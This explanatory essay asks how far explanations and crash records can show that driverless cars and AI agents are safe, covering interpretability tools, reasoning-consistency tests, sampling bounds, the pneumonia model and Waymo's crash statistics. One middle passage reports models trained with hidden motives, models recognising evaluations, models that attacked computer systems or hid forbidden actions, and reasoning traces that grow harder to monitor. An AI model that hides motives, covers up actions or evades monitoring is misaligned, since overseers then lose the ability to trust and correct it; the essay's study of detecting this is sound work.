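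Yet Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in fewer than half of the scenes. The mismatch may come partly from the measure, because a car that moves left around a parked lorry and then returns to its lane, or follows a bend, can end up on either side. But the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart, so a passenger who read the text would have learned almost nothing about which side the car would end on.

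Manalu and colleagues also erased the object cited as the reason in a model's output, such as a stopped truck, from the footage and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models can work out causes, using 7,285 questions about real street scenes. A typical question is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Of the 13 models tested, ten were built for driving. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46% for this mix of questions. Models that answered better were not reliably better at predicting the car's path in the altered scene, though a comparison of so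 few models could miss a modest link.

Developers can train models to make their reasons and behaviour more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a model that had only learned from examples scored 27.7% for overall consistency. Training that rewarded consistency raised the score substantially but made the predicted path about 5% less accurate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking consistency while the car is driving. That could catch a car that announces a stop and keeps going, but ORION would pass many such checks even though the meaning of its reasons had no effect on its driving.

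### Tools that read internal activity

Researchers can also bypass the model's own explanation and examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. The simplest tool is a probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations from examples with and without a concept, such as a red light, and finds the pattern that best separates the two groups. The probe can score any new input for that concept. Like the traffic-light states that Wayve decodes, the score shows what information the network contains, but not whether the network uses that information.

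A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. To avoid this limitation, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or other models then name each feature from the inputs that activate it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early excitement about these dictionaries faded. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

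A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations directly into sentences. It starts with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in the activation if the second copy can rebuild it. But a person could still misunderstand the description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

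Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors with the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other tools. The tool helped, but auditors who used it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. In other tests, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, which suggests that the tool detects something real.

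The tool also produces false details. One description referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Checking the text easily reveals an error like this, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

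Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding has proven difficult to reach, and partial explanations have become more urgent. Anthropic has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

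Lindsey also worries that written reasoning will become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

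### How short an explanation can be

Mathematics may also limit how completely a model can be explained. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. A simple counting argument shows why this could be true.

A rule that decides whether to brake based on ten yes-or-no inputs must cover 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 input combinations. It can give either answer for each, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules. There are only 2<sup>k</sup> different explanations of k bits, so 1,000-bit explanations could identify at most one rule in 2<sup>24</sup>, or about one in 17 million. Almost every rule therefore needs an explanation roughly as long as the full table of its answers. That table takes up no more space than two lines of text for ten inputs, but it takes more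 than a billion bits for thirty, and a camera image has far more than thirty inputs.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related theorem about individual models, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. An explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be a shorter description of the same behaviour, so the model would be less complex than assumed. The theorem does not determine whether the mismatches matter. They might occur only for combinations of sensor readings that never arise, or they might occur when a child steps out from behind a van. The paper also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it covers only a limited range of inputs, which helps to explain the appeal of methods such as LIME.

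Checking a short explanation can be harder than writing it. One example is the claim that a car brakes whenever its camera and radar both detect a person, whatever its other inputs are. A tester can try all 256 combinations of eight other yes-or-no inputs, but trying every combination of 98 would take about ten trillion years at a billion tests per second. Someone who knows how the network works may be able to rule out many combinations at once, but that requires some of the understanding the explanation was meant to provide.

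Real systems have more structure than random rules. The short rule "brake if any sensor detects a person" gives the answer for all 1,024 combinations of ten inputs. Trained networks must also have a good deal of structure, since even 34 billion parameters take up far less space than a table of answers for every possible camera image. It is less clear whether people can recognise that structure. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, that roughly 90% of the units in one language model have a single main function. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and the post describes the work as important but some of the excitement about it as overblown. Even if the estimate is correct, an engineer who knew what each unit did would still have to work out how the units combine to produce a decision.

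An explanation also does not have to cover everything the system does. How a car chooses between two empty lanes has little effect on whether it brakes for pedestrians, so an engineer can leave it out. This makes the task much smaller, but someone has to decide in advance what matters for safety. An explanation limited to the situations Uber's engineers had in mind could have been short and accurate but still left out a pedestrian crossing mid-block, as happened in Tempe.

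## What an explanation can and cannot show about safety

An explanation can describe exactly what caused a car's behaviour without showing that the car is safe. Uber's rule of waiting one second before braking hard was dangerous, even though it was easy to understand and any faithful account of the software would have included it.

A safety claim also needs a rate, which most explanations do not contain. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a single output, from global explanations, which account for the model as a whole. A local explanation might show that a car braked because its lidar detected a cyclist, but not whether it will brake for the next one. A global explanation might show that the car fails to detect people in white coats against snow. That identifies a hazard, but the resulting crash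 rate depends on how often people in white coats cross snowy streets in front of the car, which nobody could learn from the network's parameters alone. To put an upper bound on the failure rate, an operator has to count outcomes or combine a global explanation with data about the world.

### Explaining a sample of decisions

An operator might try to get a rate by explaining many individual decisions. Suppose it picks 1,000 of its cars' decisions at random, obtains a perfectly faithful explanation of each, and finds that every one rested on sound reasons. If the true share of unsound decisions is p, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

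p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of decisions are unsound. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n decisions contains no unsound ones, this upper bound is about 3/n.

This is a weak result for a system that decides many times per mile. At an assumed 100 decisions per mile, a 0.3% rate of unsound decisions would mean one roughly every three miles. Most would do no harm, but if one in 1,000 led to a serious crash, the fleet would have 300 serious crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. The clean sample does not suggest the fleet is anywhere near this bad, but it cannot rule that out.

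On the same assumptions, reviewers would have to explain about 1.4 million decisions without finding an unsound one to bring the bound down to the human benchmark. At a minute each, that would take one person about twelve years of full-time work. This is still far quicker than relying on crash records, which would require 1.4 billion decisions, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash. Explanations help because they reveal bad decisions that happened to do no harm. However, the time saved depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the operator would have to estimate from crashes and near misses. If the true figure were one in ten, the same sample would be compatible with a crash rate 100 times higher.

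The arithmetic is the same for AI agents. A developer who claims that an agent deletes a customer's records less than once in 100,000 tasks needs about 300,000 tasks without such a deletion to support the claim. Explaining 1,000 of those tasks would only support a claim that the rate is below about one in 330.

The sample must also represent the driving the claim is about. A thousand decisions from a few trips contain less information than a thousand from separate trips, because a car makes many nearly identical decisions as it approaches a junction. A bound calculated from driving on dry summer streets does not cover snow, and it may no longer apply once the company retrains the model.

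### Rules that cover every case

An explanation can establish much more than sampling can when it reveals a general rule that someone can check for all cases. Suppose hand-written code passes on the speed that a driving network outputs or 25 mph, whichever is lower. An engineer who reads this code can prove that the car's speed command never exceeds 25 mph, even in situations that no camera has recorded, which a billion random tests could not prove. Similarly, if an AI agent's account has no permission to delete records, no mistake in the agent's reasoning will let it delete them through that account.

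These proofs work because they concern simple code around the network, so the engineer doesn't need to understand the network itself. But they cover only the stated rule. A car that never exceeds 25 mph can still hit a pedestrian. To prove that it always stops for pedestrians, someone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of sensor readings, which nobody can do by hand.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to reason about networks themselves in this way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. A tester who saw only inputs and outputs would need roughly 10<sup>18</sup> samples to estimate that probability. A tester who knew the structure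 could estimate each condition separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they were failures of a car's camera, lidar and radar, heavy snow might cause all three at once. If the sensors always failed together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC does not expect people to read its explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, but an algorithm could use it to calculate how often the network fails. Unlike sampling, the algorithm must never rely on the assumption that inputs it has not examined resemble those it has. If this worked, an operator could support a safety claim with an explanation that no passenger or regulator could follow.

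Some evidence suggests that the approach can work, though nobody can yet use it to calculate a driving model's crash rate. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research by people from ARC, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating how often rare outputs occur. In a 2026 update, one of ARC's researchers describes an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a simple type of network, when its performance is averaged over random parameters. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher acknowledges that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find and use that structure.

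### The pneumonia model

Explanations are better for finding faults than for showing that none remain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

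The project also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's later account, reports that the team asked doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

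Accuracy scores did not reveal this hazard. The patients in the test data had also received the usual care, so a model scored better if it rated asthma patients as low-risk. The score measured how well the model predicted who would die under that care, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. Sending patients home based on the model's predictions would have changed the care under which those predictions were accurate.

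The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead, in which the asthma error was a single number that anyone could change.

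Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, and a few terms for pairs of features. An expert can inspect any curve and redraw or remove it. The model's AUC was 0.86, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.84 on the same data. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either of these two patterns. An oddly shaped curve for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because that was the code for a normal or unmeasured rate.

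A readable model helps only if its reader notices what is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. But every patient's outcome depended partly on the care they received, so the data may also have understated the risk for other groups in ways that looked plausible. If treatment made 70-year-olds look slightly safer than they would be at home, the age curve would still look normal. The team could also have found the underlying problem without looking inside any model, by asking whether records of treated patients can show what would happen to untreated ones.

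### Wrong reasons, accidents and appeals

The asthma rule is one example of a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes another, a network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and is not medical evidence, though hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move. Such a network may do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment. An explanation showing that the network uses the word can reveal this risk before the equipment changes, but a high score on the old images cannot.

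Rudin thinks that even an explanation added to a black box afterwards would have exposed this problem. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that such explanations may not reveal misleading correlations of this kind.

People sometimes misinterpret an accurate prediction. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer might treat a low forecast as evidence that an applicant is not diligent, although the system has never measured diligence. Knowing what the system predicts would be enough to expose this mistake.

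After an accident, investigators need a local explanation, which shows why one particular event happened. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given during a drive would help drivers much in practice. They suggest that using a more powerful but harder to understand model may be justifiable, as long as investigators can still obtain explanations after an incident.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how a developer can then use the investigation as part of an argument for safety. The developer compares possible causes of a failure and tests them, for example by disabling parts of the system, then fixes the cause and checks that the hazard is gone. The argument covers only the hazard the developer investigated, just as Uber's simulation covered only the Tempe crash.

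Explanations can also help people challenge decisions about themselves. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this from justifying the use of a system as a whole. A person contesting a decision has to find the error themselves and needs enough information to demand that the institution revoke the decision. Justifying the system requires its developers and operators to show that it is reliable for everyone it affects.

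Huang and Grote focus on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". These are easy to understand but poor at revealing errors in data or computation. If the bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment, for example, the applicant might learn about the income threshold but not the false record. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

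### Interpretable models and tested black boxes

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People can follow these models directly, as they can a short list of rules, so no separate explanation is needed. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from a Florida county, a model with three rules based on age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

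People can also make a model more accurate over time if they can read it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by understanding the models, which helped them correct the data and discover false assumptions. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

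*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a comparison less favourable to interpretable models, in which a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model similar to Caruana's reached 0.900. The researchers then built predictors from explanations of the black box, and these were almost as accurate as the black box itself. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with added explanations works well on these datasets. But the explanations also needed testing, because a coding mistake during development reversed every explanation from one method. The researchers now check for this with a model whose behaviour they already know.

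A difference of 0.017 in AUC may matter to a hospital, but neither this result nor Rudin's examples settle the question for driving. AUC summarises performance over many cases, so two models with the same score can fail in very different rare situations. Rudin's strongest evidence also concerns records with meaningful entries, such as age and previous offences. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but the proposed rule would not apply where no equally accurate interpretable driving system exists.

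People who accept opaque tools often point out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Trials can establish that a treatment works without explaining it, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, regulators should approve a model for the specific task on which it has performed well in tests, and rejecting a more accurate model because it is opaque can lead to avoidable deaths.

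Huang and Grote describe the statistical basis for this position. If the test set is large enough and the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases, test performance reliably predicts performance in use, whether or not anyone understands the model. Both conditions are hard to meet for rare failures in a changing environment. A drug trial in which none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect gives the same 0.3% bound as the sample of driving decisions, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Aspirin also keeps the same active ingredient from year to year, whereas a driverless fleet may receive a retrained model every few months.

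Medical AI and robotaxis also differ in who acts on the output. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor can order another test if a recommendation looks odd, but a robotaxi has no driver to question its decision.

Supporters of added explanations have a more modest reply to Rudin. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate how a black box works, but argues that they can still help users understand what it does, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Most of these benefits require a person who works with the system, so they could apply to someone who supervises an AI agent, but hardly to a passenger in a robotaxi.

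McDermid and colleagues treat explanation as one kind of evidence in a wider argument for safety. They disagree with Rudin's view that critical decisions always require interpretable models, because more powerful methods may perform better. They also expect explanation to become more important, since tests of trained models are unlikely to become as rigorous as those of conventional safety-critical software. The limits of testing are a reason to want more evidence, but they do not make a given explanation any stronger. They also note that explanation methods cannot supply good reasons for a design. For example, a method may show how strongly a car's pedestrian detector responds to life-size photographs of people on the side of a bus, but the developers still have to justify accepting these false alarms in order to miss fewer real pedestrians.

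Developers of driverless cars disagree about how to show that their cars are safe. Some argue for safety by numbers, pointing to how far their cars have driven and how rarely they crash. Others argue for safety by design. They assume that a car can kill someone and ask what happens if a sensor fails or a pedestrian does something unexpected. Crash records include crashes with causes nobody foresaw, but rare crashes take many millions of miles to measure. Good design can remove a rare hazard before it hurts anyone, but only if someone thinks of the hazard, and Uber's engineers did not think of people crossing mid-block. If a fleet moves from a desert city to a snowy one, its old crash record may no longer apply. Engineers could at least use a good account of the design to decide what to check again, such as how far the lidar can detect objects through falling snow.

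## Judging safety from crash records

An operator can use crash records to argue that its cars are safe without explaining how they work. It divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with a limit. If the observed rate is far below the limit, either the true rate is also below it or the operator has been lucky. The operator can calculate how likely so few crashes would be if the true rate were at the limit. The same reasoning applies whether the driver is a set of hand-written rules, a trained network or a person.

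Crash comparisons have to use rates, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Past crash rates are a guide to future safety only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, as reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Several disputes over Waymo's record are about whether those conditions hold.

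### The rule of three

The 3/n bound for a sample of decisions also works for miles. If a fleet causes F deaths per mile on average, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next, its chance of driving n miles without a death is very close to e<sup>−nF</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

e<sup>−nF</sup> = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3.00 and n ≈ 3/F

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the rule of three to the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9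 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for injuries.

The requirement grows once someone dies. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing k events when m are expected. The upper limit is the value of m at which the chance of seeing k or fewer events is 5%. For one death, solving e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.74.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on expected deaths | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
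|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Even a fleet safer than human drivers may need far more miles than this to prove it, because it will probably have some deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer. For a fleet with half the human death rate, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles.

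Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven itself about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since collected most of its miles by carrying passengers, and its ridership has grown quickly. When it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. In September 2026 it gave roughly 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

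### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are its latest figures, which it released in late September, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported. They include every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

- Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles, and 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes.
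- The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, and 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes.

Waymo's vehicles had 182 crashes, 841 (82%) fewer than expected at the benchmark rate. This difference is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, far below the benchmark.

The benchmark for human drivers is also an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where its cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, counting crashes gives a rate of one per 200 miles, which would make a robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles look worse than either driver, though its record is the same as theirs. The researchers also give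 more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile.

Finally, they correct for crashes that drivers never reported to the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would leave 68% in police records, so they divide the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

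| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars look best in San Francisco mainly because the estimated human rate there is high, so any doubt about that estimate also applies to the 90% figure.

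The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which a car can do less to prevent when it is the one hit from behind.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736 with a usable description.

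Many of the recorded incidents were scrapes that a human driver would have ignored. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. Only 22% of the incidents met this test, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

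Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 in police records for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

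The judgments were subjective, and the researchers knew they were reading about driverless cars, but they checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Such signs appeared in 16% of the incidents they had judged not worth reporting and 68% of those they had judged clearly reportable, so the judgments were not arbitrary.

The human injury rate of 1.49 is less than half of Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and they averaged over whole urban areas. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. But their injury rate for Waymo is also lower than the company's, partly because they left out minor complaints that a human driver would probably not have reported. The two methods therefore give nearly the same percentage from very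 different rates. Even comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49, which is unfair to Waymo, would leave Waymo 55% lower.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present federal reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues also call their study's method unsustainable, because the number of crash descriptions to read grows with the fleets.

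### Disputes over the comparison

Both analyses compare Waymo with everyone who drives in the same places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not by itself make a fleet safe. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate because the number of miles they drive is unknown. Waymo instead compares its system with an attentive driver in simulations.

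Insurance claims can be used to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment than older ones. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. They had 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

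Professional drivers may be a harder standard for autonomous cars to meet. A 2026 study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, reported by Gothamist, found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire fleet. But the study compared Waymo's driving in other cities with driving in New York, which has a far lower road death rate than the rest of the country. City Journal describes another analysis, in which Waymo did better overall than New York's professional drivers and about as well on fatal crashes. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the Hunter study, argues that Waymo's safety claims are poorly supported because its cars have not driven enough. The same lack of driving would also make the study's figure of 1.5 less reliable.

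Some researchers object that Waymo analyses its own record. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says he has seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo replies that anyone can download its mileage and a list of its crashes, linked to the federal reports, and that journals have reviewed its methods. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* adds that journalists at Understanding AI regularly check how the company classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors.

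The IIHS study addresses part of Liu's objection because its authors do not work for Waymo, though two of them had helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies. The study still relied on the company's mileage figures and crash descriptions. Overstated mileage would lower the calculated crash rate in both analyses.

Koopman's best-known criticism of the injury figures is that robotaxis often drive empty. By his account, an ordinary taxi has one person inside half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5, while a robotaxi is empty half the time and has one person inside the other half, an average of 0.5. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if both drove equally well. The IIHS data support the general point. Of the 64 Waymo cars in its sample, 31 were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage,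 compared with 55% of the others.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% below the benchmark, and empty seats cannot explain that reduction. They may, however, explain some of the gap between the 68% and 81% in the IIHS study.

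Waymo's crash record also depends partly on remote staff, who can give a car information when it requests help in a confusing situation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety figures mean little without details of this help. Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance. Because the crash rate measures the cars and the staff together, it might not hold if fewer people supported each car.

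Koopman also thinks that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car. On Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But robotaxi rides that replace train journeys or walks add to the number of crashes, because they don't replace any human driving.

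### Software updates and new roads

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman argues that a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Liu also doubts that combining the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0 is fair. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that it tests every major update before release.

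The time needed to rebuild the evidence after a reset depends on the type of harm. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Suppose a new version had three injury crashes in its first 4 million miles, about what Waymo's current rate predicts. The Poisson upper limit for three events is 7.75, which gives a rate of at most 1.9 per million miles, about half the benchmark. Waymo could therefore re-establish its claim about injuries within weeks of an update, but it would lose years of evidence about deaths.

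A combined record can also hide a bad version. If an update doubled the injury rate for 4 million miles, it would add about three crashes to the total of 182, too few to notice in the overall figure. The same problem arises with AI agents when a developer replaces the underlying model but keeps quoting the old one's success rate.

The fairly steady crash rates across five metropolitan areas give some reason to expect similar results in another warm city with similar streets, but they are little help in predicting performance in snow or on freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

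### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo's cars have now driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but not without deaths. By about 127 million miles, they had been involved in two fatal crashes, though Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates a rate of one death for every 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one for every 80 million.

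Two events are too few for this comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the American average to more than four times that average. The calculation also mixes units. A national rate counts each death once and divides by everyone's miles. One of the two events was a seven-car crash, and Raifman's method would count the death in that crash once for each of the seven cars.

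Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agree that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear answer. Koopman estimates that it would need around 2 billion miles, close to the 1.8 billion needed for a fleet that halves the death rate.

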